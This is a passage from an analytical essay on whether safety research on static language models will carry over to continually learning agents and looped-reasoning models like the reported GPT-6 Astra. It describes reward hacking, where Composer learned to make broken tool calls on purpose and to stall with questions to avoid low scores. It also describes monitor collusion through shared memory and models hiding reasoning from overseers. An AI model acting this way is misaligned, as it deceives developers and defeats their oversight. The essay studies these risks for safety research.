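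Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn in the way human brains do, is much less optimistic. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), he argues that if an AI keeps rewriting its weights, later learning will dilute its inclination to be nice. Suppose character training makes up 5 per cent of a model's original training, and each month of learning adds half the original amount. After two years, the total is 13 times the original, and character training makes up about 0.4 per cent of it.

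A developer could keep character training at 5 per cent of each month's learning too. The share of training is only a rough measure of influence, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results give this approach some support. They limited the loss of safety by adding one safety example for every ten others, though they tested this over only three tasks. Dilution is also a problem only for agents that update their weights. An agent with fixed weights keeps all of its original training, even if its notes change how it behaves.

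An agent that starts with a well-trained character may still behave differently years later. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the tasks the institution needs. It treats giving these systems the intended values and keeping them aligned over long periods as separate questions.

### Small steps between versions

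In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes asks whether alignment would survive a large change in what AI can do. A commenter on the essay argues that progress will probably be continuous, and that if each model is only 10 per cent more capable than the one before, methods that align one model should probably work on the next. Developers can also learn from each model and add whatever was missing to the training data or to the written rules for model behaviour.

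This argument assumes that capability grows in small steps, and that a small step in capability only slightly changes the properties that safety methods depend on. The second assumption is doubtful even for static models. OpenAI's models, for example, became much better at controlling their reasoning text within about six months. A developer who relied on models being bad at this would have had little time to adjust.

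Small changes also add up. If each update left 98 per cent of the findings valid, only 36 per cent would still be valid after 50 updates. Methods are less affected, because researchers can refit a probe or repeat a test after each update, which stops errors from accumulating. Continuity is therefore a better reason to expect methods to carry over than to expect findings to, as long as developers have the resources to keep checking.

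Byrnes objects that past releases only show how language models improve when people give them more layers, new data and new training methods. Humans have had basically the same brains for 100,000 years, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning without outside help. An AI that learned this way could change greatly between releases, and the size of the steps between past models would be little help in predicting how far it would go.

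The change could still be gradual, as Byrnes accepts. The commenter finds the prospect of such learning frightening too, but would be surprised if it arrived without warning. A gradual change would give developers time to respond, provided they were already measuring how far their systems could improve without help.

### Readable updates and tested snapshots

More of the existing research would apply if developers limited how their models learn. If an agent learned only by writing notes, circuit analyses would still describe the deployed weights. If a company released only tested snapshots, evaluators could keep using their current tests.

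Some parts of a learning system might also stay static by design. In trusted monitoring, developers use a weaker model they trust to check the outputs of a stronger agent they don't. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that developers will keep the monitor's weights fixed and limit its access to the agent's memories, because changes to either could make the monitor less trustworthy. Research on static models would then apply directly to the monitor, even if the agent changed every day.

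Other forms of oversight would be weakened more. In untrusted monitoring, the monitor is about as capable as the agent, and the developer relies on the two being unable to coordinate. A shared memory that people can't read would give the two models a way to collude. If the developer denied the monitor access to that memory, the monitor would have less information than the agent. Trusted editing, in which a trusted model corrects the agent's outputs before anyone acts on them, has a similar problem, because an editor without access to the agent's memories may be unable to make corrections that look plausible to the agent.

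Behaviour can change even when the tools still work, which weakens the argument from readable updates. Shao and colleagues' coding agent had fixed weights and readable strategies, yet its refusals of malicious requests fell by almost half. A circuit analysis of its weights would still have been accurate, but its original refusal rate would have been badly misleading. The argument is therefore stronger for methods and findings about a model's internals than for findings about its behaviour. It also assumes that notes are enough for the learning people want. Byrnes disputes this for open-ended learning in the comments on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*.

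### Handing over to AI researchers

Results from static models may not have to last forever. They might only have to last until static models can help align the learning systems that replace them. This argument has three premises:

1. Static models will become good enough to do much of the research on aligning learning systems.
2. Existing methods will keep those models honest while they do it.
3. The research will be finished before learning systems become dangerous.

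*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists automating safety research as a possible benefit of continual learning. The handover argument depends on this help coming earlier, from models that don't yet learn continually.

Byrnes calls this a chicken-and-egg error. He thinks AI tools might make alignment researchers perhaps 50 per cent more productive. But he thinks making them ten times as productive, or replacing them, would require AIs that can learn on their own without limit, which are the systems the research is supposed to make safe. He wrote this before the coding agents of 2026. In his interview with Liron that year, he said he supposed he would have been surprised by how much language models can do, but he still thinks they struggle more the further a task is from their training data.

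One possible reply comes from a commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, who doubts that automating AI research requires learning many new concepts, because models already know the relevant fields and there are still plenty of improvements that need only a little new understanding. But the commenter is talking about research that makes AI more capable, where a researcher can often check an improvement by running a test. Byrnes includes alignment among the subjects that have no external source of correct answers. Static models might therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, which would make the third premise harder to meet.

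The second premise is also less likely to hold the longer the work takes. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each month of corrupting the research without anyone noticing. The chance of this happening at least once is about 6 per cent over six months and 21 per cent over two years.

### Methods that learning could improve

Some safety methods might work better on learning agents than on static models. When a deployed model mishandles a new kind of situation, developers now often respond by rewriting its standing instructions. Retraining a learning agent on the case might be a more robust fix, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*

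Memory could also improve self-reports. Confession training teaches a model to admit what it did wrong. But at OpenAI, at least, the system removes a model's reasoning from its context once it has answered, so the model may lack important information when asked to confess. An agent with a detailed memory of its past actions would have that information.

Stored memories also give an overseer more to inspect. One commenter on the essay suggests that an agent's choices about what to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because those choices are harder to fake. The commenter adds that an overseer that learned alongside the agent might stop the agent from repeatedly exploiting the same biases.

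These arguments assume that developers control what the agent learns, but if developers can easily correct an agent, others may also be able to corrupt it easily. If a developer makes ten corrections a day while users submit 100,000 ratings, the ratings could easily have more influence. The developer could give the corrections more weight, or let only corrections change the agent, but the second option would prevent most of the learning that customers want. A fuller memory also has a limit, since it improves an agent's confession only if the agent is honest.

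### The future-self objection

Byrnes argues that people can't reliably hold even their own future selves to their present intentions. Someone who resolves at 20 to give half of every salary to charity can't force themselves to do it at 45, when they have three children and different views about charity. An aligned AI that kept learning would have the same problem. It might sincerely want to keep its values, but its later self would act on ideas its earlier self had never considered. The developer could use fresh copies of the original AI to watch the later version, but Byrnes thinks such tricks are far from a guarantee. The copies would have to judge ideas they had never learned.

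In his conversation with Liron, Byrnes explains why he expects the change to be for the worse. Imagine a data centre full of brilliant AIs, sealed off for a hundred years, in which the AIs invent entire new fields of knowledge. They can't learn these fields by imitating people, because no person has worked in them. They have to come up with ideas, select the good ones and build on those. Byrnes sees two possibilities for how they select:

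- If they ultimately select whatever gets results, they will become more and more ruthless, as the pursuit of results dilutes their inclination to be nice.
- If they select on some other basis, they will go off the rails and become less capable over time.

He concludes that the developer of such a system could have alignment or capability, but not both.

On this view, the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about future ones. Byrnes thinks current models get most of their abilities from imitating people in pre-training, and only a little from reinforcement learning, which rewards results. He cites a finding that models trained with reinforcement learning rarely reach an answer that the original model wouldn't have found in a thousand attempts. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), while he estimates that pre-training contributes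 hundreds or thousands of bits. He cautions that papers from outside the large AI companies may not reflect the companies' latest methods.

*Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die. If Byrnes is right, research on static models has mostly covered systems that got their character from imitation, and it may be of little use for understanding systems shaped mainly by results.

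One reply is that an AI could judge new ideas by its existing values as well as by their results. People sometimes do this when they notice that a career has started to undermine the goals they chose it for. Byrnes himself regards humans as proof that a mind built on rewards and planning doesn't have to be ruthless, and his research tries to explain why. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he writes that the persistence of good motives seems "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". The human example shows that a solution exists, but developers would still need to find one that works in AI and keeps working as the AI moves into unfamiliar fields.

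How much the objection matters for carry-over depends on the kind of learning. Byrnes doubts that language models can do open-ended learning, so his main concern is a type of AI that doesn't exist yet. An assistant learning a company's invoicing system can learn much of what it needs from people and doesn't have to invent a field of knowledge. His argument is a strong objection to assuming that current results will hold for every future AI, but a much weaker objection to using them for agents that learn ordinary jobs. Byrnes says he never wants to discourage work on the safety of language models.

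Unlike Byrnes, Herd is concerned with AGI built from language models with added memory and scaffolds. He calls understanding current models a start, but doesn't think it goes very far towards aligning their superhuman successors. The changes he expects to matter include improved memory and self-directed learning.

### When researchers tested newer systems

The systems that AI safety researchers study have already changed greatly once. According to Byrnes, researchers in the 2010s mostly thought about AIs that planned or learned from rewards, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, and programs that played Atari games. These systems pursued their scores without regard for anything else, and researchers expected more powerful AI to do the same.

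Language models turned out to be easier to direct than many had feared. Liron had expected that even an AI asked to make a cup of coffee might take extreme measures, but in 2026 he found that coding agents did their work, stopped and waited for the next command. But some older concerns did carry over. For example, language models trained by reinforcement learning exploit flaws in how developers score them.

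Several studies described in earlier sections also tested an existing result or method on a newer or altered system.

| Earlier result | Later system | What held | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models' explanations leave out hints that influenced them | Models trained to reason at length | They still left out simple hints in most cases | Their reasoning almost always revealed hints that took real work to use |
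| Trading agents drift from their goal under pressure | GPT-5.1 and other newer models | The simulation still revealed drift in some conditions | Direct pressure caused practically none |
| Models have little control over their reasoning text | GPT-6 Astra, about six months later | Researchers could use the same kind of test | Control was much greater, and reinforcement learning increased it |
| The Jacobian lens reads unspoken concepts | Ouro, a looped transformer | The lens worked once researchers fitted it to each loop | The usual version showed only punctuation in the first three loops |
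| Some agents carry out more harmful browser tasks than others | The same agents with memories of ordinary work | The order stayed the same, except for two agents that had been tied | All of them carried out more harmful tasks |

Methods carried over best, sometimes after researchers adapted them, and measured rates carried over worst. The rates changed in both directions. The trading agents became more resistant to pressure, while Astra became better at controlling what an overseer sees.

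Developers can also keep a practice even when the result it was meant to protect does not last. OpenAI kept its rule against directly supervising its models' reasoning, but Astra's monitorability fell.

These cases are too few to show how often results carry over in general. Only the browser agents kept anything from earlier work, and none of the systems went through months of weight updates. The successes with newer static models are therefore better evidence for the argument from small steps than for the claim that results will hold for a system that keeps learning.

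### Choosing research problems

Researchers have to choose projects before anyone can settle these arguments. Let p be the chance that the AI systems that matter will be static, and t the share of a project's value that carries over if they aren't. A project on static models then keeps

p + (1 − p)t

of its value on average. If p is 0.4 and t is 0.3, this comes to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The project keeps more than half of its value even though the systems that matter will probably not be static.

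Now consider a project on learning agents. Suppose it keeps all its value if the systems that matter learn, and a fifth of it if they are static. It is harder to do today, so the same effort achieves only a fraction e of what the static project would. Its expected value is

e[(1 − p) + 0.2p]

which is 0.68e when p is 0.4. The learning project is the better choice only if e is above 0.58/0.68, or about 0.85. If it is half as productive, its value is 0.34. The static project would then be better even if none of its value carried over, because it would still be worth 0.4.

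With e at 0.5 and t at 0.3, this result reverses when p falls below about 0.18, and the learning project becomes the better choice. If learning systems were more dangerous than static ones, so that the same progress on them was three times as valuable, the two projects would be equally good at the original p of 0.4.

Static projects also differ in t. A study that measures one model's refusal rate might have a t of 0.1 and a value of 0.46. A study that develops a way to compare two versions of a model might have a t of 0.7 and a value of 0.82, which is more than the learning project would be worth even if the learning project were no harder to do. If the handover argument is right, work on making static models honest research assistants could also have a high t, even if none of its findings applied directly to learning systems.

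But almost all alignment and interpretability research already uses static models, so another project on them may add less. If this cut the original static project's value by a third, to 0.39, the learning project would need an e of only about 0.57 to match it.

Some projects on learning agents are also not much harder, such as the tests on current agents that *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* proposes. Researchers could use existing software to give a model a notes file, run it through 50 sessions and test it after every tenth. The value of e for such a study could be close to 1. It would be much lower for a study of 1,000 successive weight updates to a leading model, which few researchers outside the large AI companies could carry out.

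## Whether developers will deploy models that keep learning

The value of research on static models depends partly on how likely the AI systems that matter are to be static. Agents that keep notes between sessions are already common, so the main uncertainty is whether developers will also let the weights change after deployment.

### What companies deploy now

Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a commentary from August 2026, says continual learning has so far meant storing text files and inserting them into an agent's context at the right moment. The results can be clumsy. For example, Claude's memory might lead it to end an answer about fruit flies by connecting them to the user's job search.

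Cursor goes further and trains the weights of Composer, its coding model, on data from customers' use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes only about five hours, so the training data stays close to the current version's behaviour. This reduces the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps.

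When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These are modest gains, and the training also taught Composer two ways to cheat:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so that it never received the bad score.
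- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

Cursor corrected the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users notice when their work isn't done. But users don't always object to behavior that is bad for them. For example, people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o liked it.

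Every user gets the same tested weights, so Composer is closer to a rapid succession of static models than to an agent that changes as it works. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the tests cover anything besides coding. They are also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would give Cursor more models to test.

Several start-ups announced related products in late 2026. Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their work applications and retrain it automatically on feedback. Harvey and Rogo use it to train models for contract analysis and business valuation, according to Inc. Russia. Noeri, which raised $110 million, plans to build systems that correct their own instructions, change how they use tools and retrain individual models where necessary. Inc. Russia notes that Noeri hasn't published results from customers.

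According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), Devotion AI Labs uses a second model that learns how an organisation works and rewrites prompts before they reach an unchanged frontier model. Interpretability results for the frontier model would still apply, but its inputs would come from a model that keeps changing.

### Notes or weights

Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that context and skills (instruction files that an agent loads when needed) would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, became more optimistic about this approach the same month. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it searched his earlier projects for similar problems and used what it found, such as an unexpected step in preparing a dataset. He considered this a kind of learning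 on the job, and it required no breakthrough.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the lessons a model learns on the job have to go back into its weights. He first gives the opposing argument that, if new employees take six months to become useful, perhaps a model could fit six months of work into its context window.

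Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives rough estimates of how much context a model would need to hold months of work. If the work is recorded as screenshots, a million tokens cover at most half an hour and ten million cover about six hours. At that rate, six months of full-time work, or roughly 1,000 hours, would take about 1.7 billion tokens. If text and audio are enough, Epoch AI thinks around 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience.

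Even if such windows become practical, Patel doubts that a model should store everything. People compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases, whereas a key-value cache keeps growing as the model learns from more users. He also thinks AI companies are wasting their most valuable data. He estimates that they use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to serve users, and this work does little to improve the models.

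Patel also argues that agents can't practice some kinds of work many times in parallel. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task, each with its own copy of the software, but they can't all fight the same election or court case. An agent has to learn such work from a few real attempts. This is a good reason for models to learn in deployment, but a weaker reason to store the lessons in the weights, since an agent could also write them down.

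In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes claims that real understanding has to be in the weights. He concedes that a language model could in principle compute anything from its context, because it can follow a program's steps without understanding what the program does. His example is a model whose training data contained no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. If he is right, putting textbooks in this model's context would not give it the understanding that training on them would. The AIs in his sealed data centre would face this problem with every field they invented.

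Byrnes also doubts that language models working alone could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, so his argument doesn't imply that companies will soon deploy such models. Researchers could test a small part of his argument by filtering one subject out of a model's pre-training data, then comparing a copy that has textbooks on the subject in its context with a copy trained on them. The result would also matter to developers who filter dangerous biology out of pre-training data.

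Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of work in mind. Ball's agent already understood datasets and only needed a fact about one of them, while Byrnes is concerned with fields that nobody has invented yet. Notes could be enough for many office jobs and still fail for open-ended science. It is harder to tell whether they are enough for the unwritten knowledge of a particular workplace, which Patel thinks current models don't learn well. The modest gains in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark give him some support, but the benchmark didn't test weight updates, so the results don't show that updating weights would work better.

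### Obstacles to separate weights for each user

Cursor's updates are shared. Giving each user a model with its own changing weights would be harder, for several reasons.

A company would have to check every copy of a model that keeps learning for catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded Oak Lab, whose plans depend on his being right.

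*Serving cost.* A server can process many customers' requests together because they all use the same weights. Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that giving each customer separate weights would prevent this. Storage would also be expensive. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, each copy would take up about a terabyte, so 10,000 customers would need about 10,000 terabytes. Updating only a small adapter for each customer would require far less storage.

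Mowshowitz argues that a company that trained lessons into a model's weights would have to repeat the training every few months, when a better model came out, or stay one model behind. Notes are easier to transfer because the next model can read them.

*Privacy.* A user can read and delete a note, but finding and removing one person's information from a model's weights is much harder. If many customers share the weights, something learned from one of them might appear in another's session.

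One safety researcher suggested that AI companies have held back from continual learning because they can't know what users will write, and so can't control what a model will learn from them.

Better methods could reduce the first two problems, and the third would matter less if new models came out less often. Privacy and control would remain difficult even if learning worked perfectly. Knoche expects the first uses to be updates that developers compute offline and share among many users. He thinks large companies might also pay for their own continually updated models, since a senior engineer can cost them more than $200,000 a year.

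Some of the people building these systems want a person to approve each change. Noeri's developers say it will explain its proposed improvements and send them to the customer's staff. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 27-billion-weight model directly edited some of its own weights. Its best edit raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, while three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The researchers want a person to approve every model edited this way. Requiring approval would give evaluators a fixed version to test, but only if the staff had time to do more than read the system's explanation.

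### A small survey

The essay sequence on continual learning draws on its own 2026 survey of safety researchers. The published answers come from nine people, who chose to take part and could skip any question. They included researchers from METR and Redwood Research as well as students.

Five of the seven who answered put the chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years below 50 per cent, and three put it below 30 per cent. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems would learn continually, and three put the chance above 70 per cent. The survey defined transformative AI as systems able to do, without human help, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.

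These answers are compatible because learning agents could take more than three years to spread and still arrive before transformative AI. With only six or seven respondents, one changed answer would move either result by 14 to 17 percentage points. The individual forecasts also differed by as much as 70 points.

Some of the difference came from the wording. One respondent gave a 40 per cent chance of widespread agents, but would have given about 65 per cent for working prototypes that were not in general use because of cost, reliability or security. According to two comments, the survey's definition required weight updates, which would exclude an agent that writes its own skills. Another respondent thought continual learning might be closer than the question implied, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and skill files.

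### Forecasts and what would count as success

Public forecasts have the same problem, as the table shows.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 | An AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 | The same |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Summer 2025 | Less difficult than it seems; no date | Not defined |
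| Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | October 2025 | About a decade | Agents overcome several weaknesses, including this one |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | December 2025 | During 2026 | A "satisfying" solution |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Clear within the year | Skills and context are good enough |

By Patel's standard, AI had not yet succeeded in late November 2026. His 2025 example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences and audience as well as a person would. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, but still can't be his video editor.

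That also counts against Douglas's forecast if a satisfying solution means learning like a person. If it means a coding agent that makes good use of its notes, Douglas and Mowshowitz could both claim some success. Amodei's remark is even harder to check, because he may think AI doesn't need to learn the way people do. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei said in February that the difference between how people and models learn probably doesn't matter. He placed learning from context somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

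Update frequency is also a poor measure of success. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, the leading AI model's weights change daily by early 2027. Cursor has already updated Composer more often than that, but few people would say that Composer learns a job the way a person does.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, although earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He still thinks current models lack basic learning abilities, but no longer expects this to delay progress for long. Much of AI research consists of well-defined problems with results that are easy to check, so he thinks narrow AIs could automate it and then discover better ways to learn.

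Kokotajlo had made much the same argument against Patel's 2032 forecast the year before. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo says that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. After that, he expects AIs that learn quickly and flexibly from experience. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will speed up its own development this dramatically over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

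Safety research will be affected by how developers arrive at models that keep learning, as well as when. If companies gradually extend training like Cursor's, researchers will have years to study imperfect learning systems. If automated research produces effective learners within months, researchers may have very little time between the first one and widespread use. They would have to rely mainly on methods they had already tried on agents that keep notes and on models retrained many times.

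## Whether developers will adopt latent reasoning

Developers could also move some of a model's reasoning out of text, whether or not they let the model keep learning. A looped transformer still writes tokens but does more computation before each one, while a model like COCONUT can replace the written reasoning steps altogether. Developers have different incentives to adopt each design, and OpenAI may already have adopted looping.

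### What developers would gain

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) lists six arguments that developers will switch to latent reasoning and seven that they won't. The most basic argument for switching is that a token carries very little of the information in a model's activations. A model that can reason in its activations could still write its steps down when that worked better, so in principle it can do everything an ordinary model can and more. One reply is that much of the information a token leaves out may be superfluous. A model's early layers may even benefit from receiving a single word, because they can specialise in simple processing.

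Changes in how companies train models also favour latent reasoning. Passing vectors from one token to the next slows down pre-training much more than reinforcement learning, where the model has to write its answers one token at a time anyway. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much computation as post-training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 implied that the two were roughly equal.

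Looping can also reduce the computing power or memory a model needs, though estimates vary widely. Kahn writes that studies have found savings of 50 to 90 per cent in computing power. Raschka gives reasons to expect much less. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, which takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. This saves the memory that a second set of weights would need, but it doesn't shrink the key-value cache. When Nanbeige's developers made the two passes share a cache, the model performed worse. *SMELT*'s estimate, a saving of less than 20 per cent in training computation, is probably a better guide because it came from a fairer comparison.

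Finally, latent reasoning might make a model harder to copy. US companies have accused Chinese competitors of training models on the outputs of American models, including their written reasoning. Kahn points out that competitors have less to copy if some of the reasoning never becomes text. This is a weak incentive for a company like OpenAI, which already hides most of its models' reasoning from users.

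### What they would lose

Written reasoning is useful to developers for reasons besides safety. They can read it to find out why a model isn't following instructions, and some use it to detect misuse or to train models to reason about safety rules. One commenter on *13 Arguments* suggests that it could also make models more capable. A model could review its reasoning, insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here" and continue from that point. If the new answer was better, the developer could train on the corrected version. A model probably couldn't edit latent reasoning in the same way, because it is a series of vectors.

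Training data also favours reasoning in text. The internet contains an enormous number of arguments and worked solutions in ordinary language, but no comparable collection of useful vectors. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code, so a model that thought in concepts far from human language would have to translate its thoughts into text.

The other obstacles are technical. Researchers have known for about 30 years that recurrence and depth can make training unstable. Deeper models also take longer to process each batch of training data. Since training runs rarely last more than six months, doubling a model's depth could halve the number of batches it can train on. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain point, increasing the batch size further helps very little.

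These obstacles are much greater for models like COCONUT than for looped transformers. A looped transformer passes no extra vectors from one token to the next, so it can still process a whole text in parallel, and it can learn from ordinary text. Instability and the extra time per batch remain problems. Developers therefore have good reason to try looping first. They may have to train a new model, because Nanbeige's developers got better results that way than by converting an existing one.

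### Two loops or hundreds

Published models have used fewer loops over time. In early 2025, Huginn averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 once trained. Ouro used four later that year. Loopie, a 20-billion-weight model from July 2026, uses two, as does Nanbeige. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. *SMELT* also used two loops in its experiments, on models with up to 54 billion weights, and repeated only the middle half of the layers.

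*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay which shares an author with *13 Arguments*, takes this pattern as a sign that more loops aren't always better. It cites small-scale work in which ordinary looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could train with 12. The author had Claude Fable summarise this literature and hadn't read most of it, so the details are less certain than the overall trend. The author knows of no published direct test of many loops in a model the size of Astra.

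The number of loops is also a poor guide to depth. Ouro applies more layers to each token with four loops (192) than Huginn does with 32 (132), because Ouro repeats its whole network. A company could truthfully say that its model uses very few loops even if the model is very deep.

### The reports about Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. The report said the technique obscured some or all of the model's reasoning, but that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the reasoning legible.

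Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's depth measure, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

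Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on September 2 that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm and said he wanted to keep it from starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is very different from a model that takes thousands of latent steps. Raschka calls looping a tiny architectural tweak and argues that by itself it hides no more of the reasoning than extra layers would, since a larger ordinary model would also need to write out less of its reasoning. However, Pachocki's figure is a ratio to a number that OpenAI hasn't published. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be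 two or three times as deep as its predecessors, an increase that would take years at the rate ordinary models have been getting deeper.

Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked three questions:

- Could OpenAI run this model at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and would it then perform better?
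- Was there an unusually large jump in what the model could do without writing?
- Would the design make it natural to increase depth enormously in a later model?

The answer to the first question depends on how OpenAI trained Astra. Huginn could use 64 loops despite rarely doing so in training, but other looped models became unpredictable in performance when they ran more loops than they had trained with. On the second question, the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest a large jump, though its size is uncertain. On the third, the small loop counts in published models give some reassurance.

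In September, according to The Stack, OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused the fall in Astra's monitorability. But in November it published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that both better pre-training and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

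The two statements are compatible, because architecture could affect monitorability in general without explaining much of what happened with Astra. But the study makes it harder to dismiss architecture as a cause. The public evidence on Astra can be divided as follows:

- *Reported:* Astra is a looped transformer, and OpenAI has limited the looping. Raschka, writing shortly after the release, noted that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed this but thought it highly likely. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, written later in 2026, treats it as a fact.
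- *Stated by OpenAI:* Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This would also be true of an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.
- *Not settled by either:* how many loops Astra uses, and whether OpenAI could raise the number cheaply. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops.

### Forecasts and where they draw the line

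Whether Astra counts as a move to latent reasoning depends on the definition. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed one for a prediction market on whether early transformative AIs will primarily use text. Under his definition, an AI doesn't primarily use text if information can pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without taking a form, such as words, that at least some people can understand. He counts only "heavy" operations, such as multiplying by a matrix of weights, and a layer contains about five of them. His threshold therefore isn't comparable with NLS depth, which counts much smaller steps.

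The threshold of 100,000 operations is very high. By Roger's estimate, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model could loop all of GPT-3 250 times and still count as text-based. At five operations per layer, Huginn with 32 loops uses about 660 and Ouro about 960. *13 Arguments* lowers the limit to 10,000, but both models are still well below it. A COCONUT-style model could exceed either limit. If each latent step took 470 operations, the figure for one large open model, it would pass 10,000 on the 22nd step and 100,000 on the 213th.

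The table compares forecasts that use different definitions.

| Forecast | What would count as a change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The leading company's AI passes vectors from one forward pass back to the start of the next | March 2027, in the scenario |
| Roger's market | More than 100,000 heavy operations without readable text | 47 per cent in 2025 that early transformative AIs would stay below this |
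| Leo Gao's market | Transformers no longer lead in language modelling by 2026 | 91 per cent in 2025 that they still would |

*13 Arguments* was slightly more confident than either market that developers would stick with transformers, but took no firm view on which approach would eventually win. Both market prices predate the reports about Astra, so they are weak evidence of what forecasters believe now. Gao's question is also a poor test of latent reasoning, because a looped transformer is still a transformer. If the reports are accurate, Astra wouldn't count as a change under any of these definitions.

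Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks such thresholds can give false comfort. He has asked experts in circuit complexity (the study of what networks of simple operations can compute) how much a limit on depth restricts a computation. So far, they have told him that the limit has to be very low to achieve much. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound" and compares it to a company saying that it monitors its models' reasoning without saying how often the monitor fails.

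Irving's view has some experimental support. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites results from open models in which those with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without writing out their reasoning. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would make the tasks about six times as long. The author isn't confident in the 1.3 figure, because the models also differed in other ways, and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

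The objection applies more to safety claims than to forecasts. A forecast needs a threshold that people can agree on, and Roger's threshold would clearly identify a model that had stopped relying on text. But a model well below it could still do a worrying amount of hidden reasoning, so a company that wants to show its model is safe has to measure what the model can do at its actual depth.

### Who would keep reasoning readable

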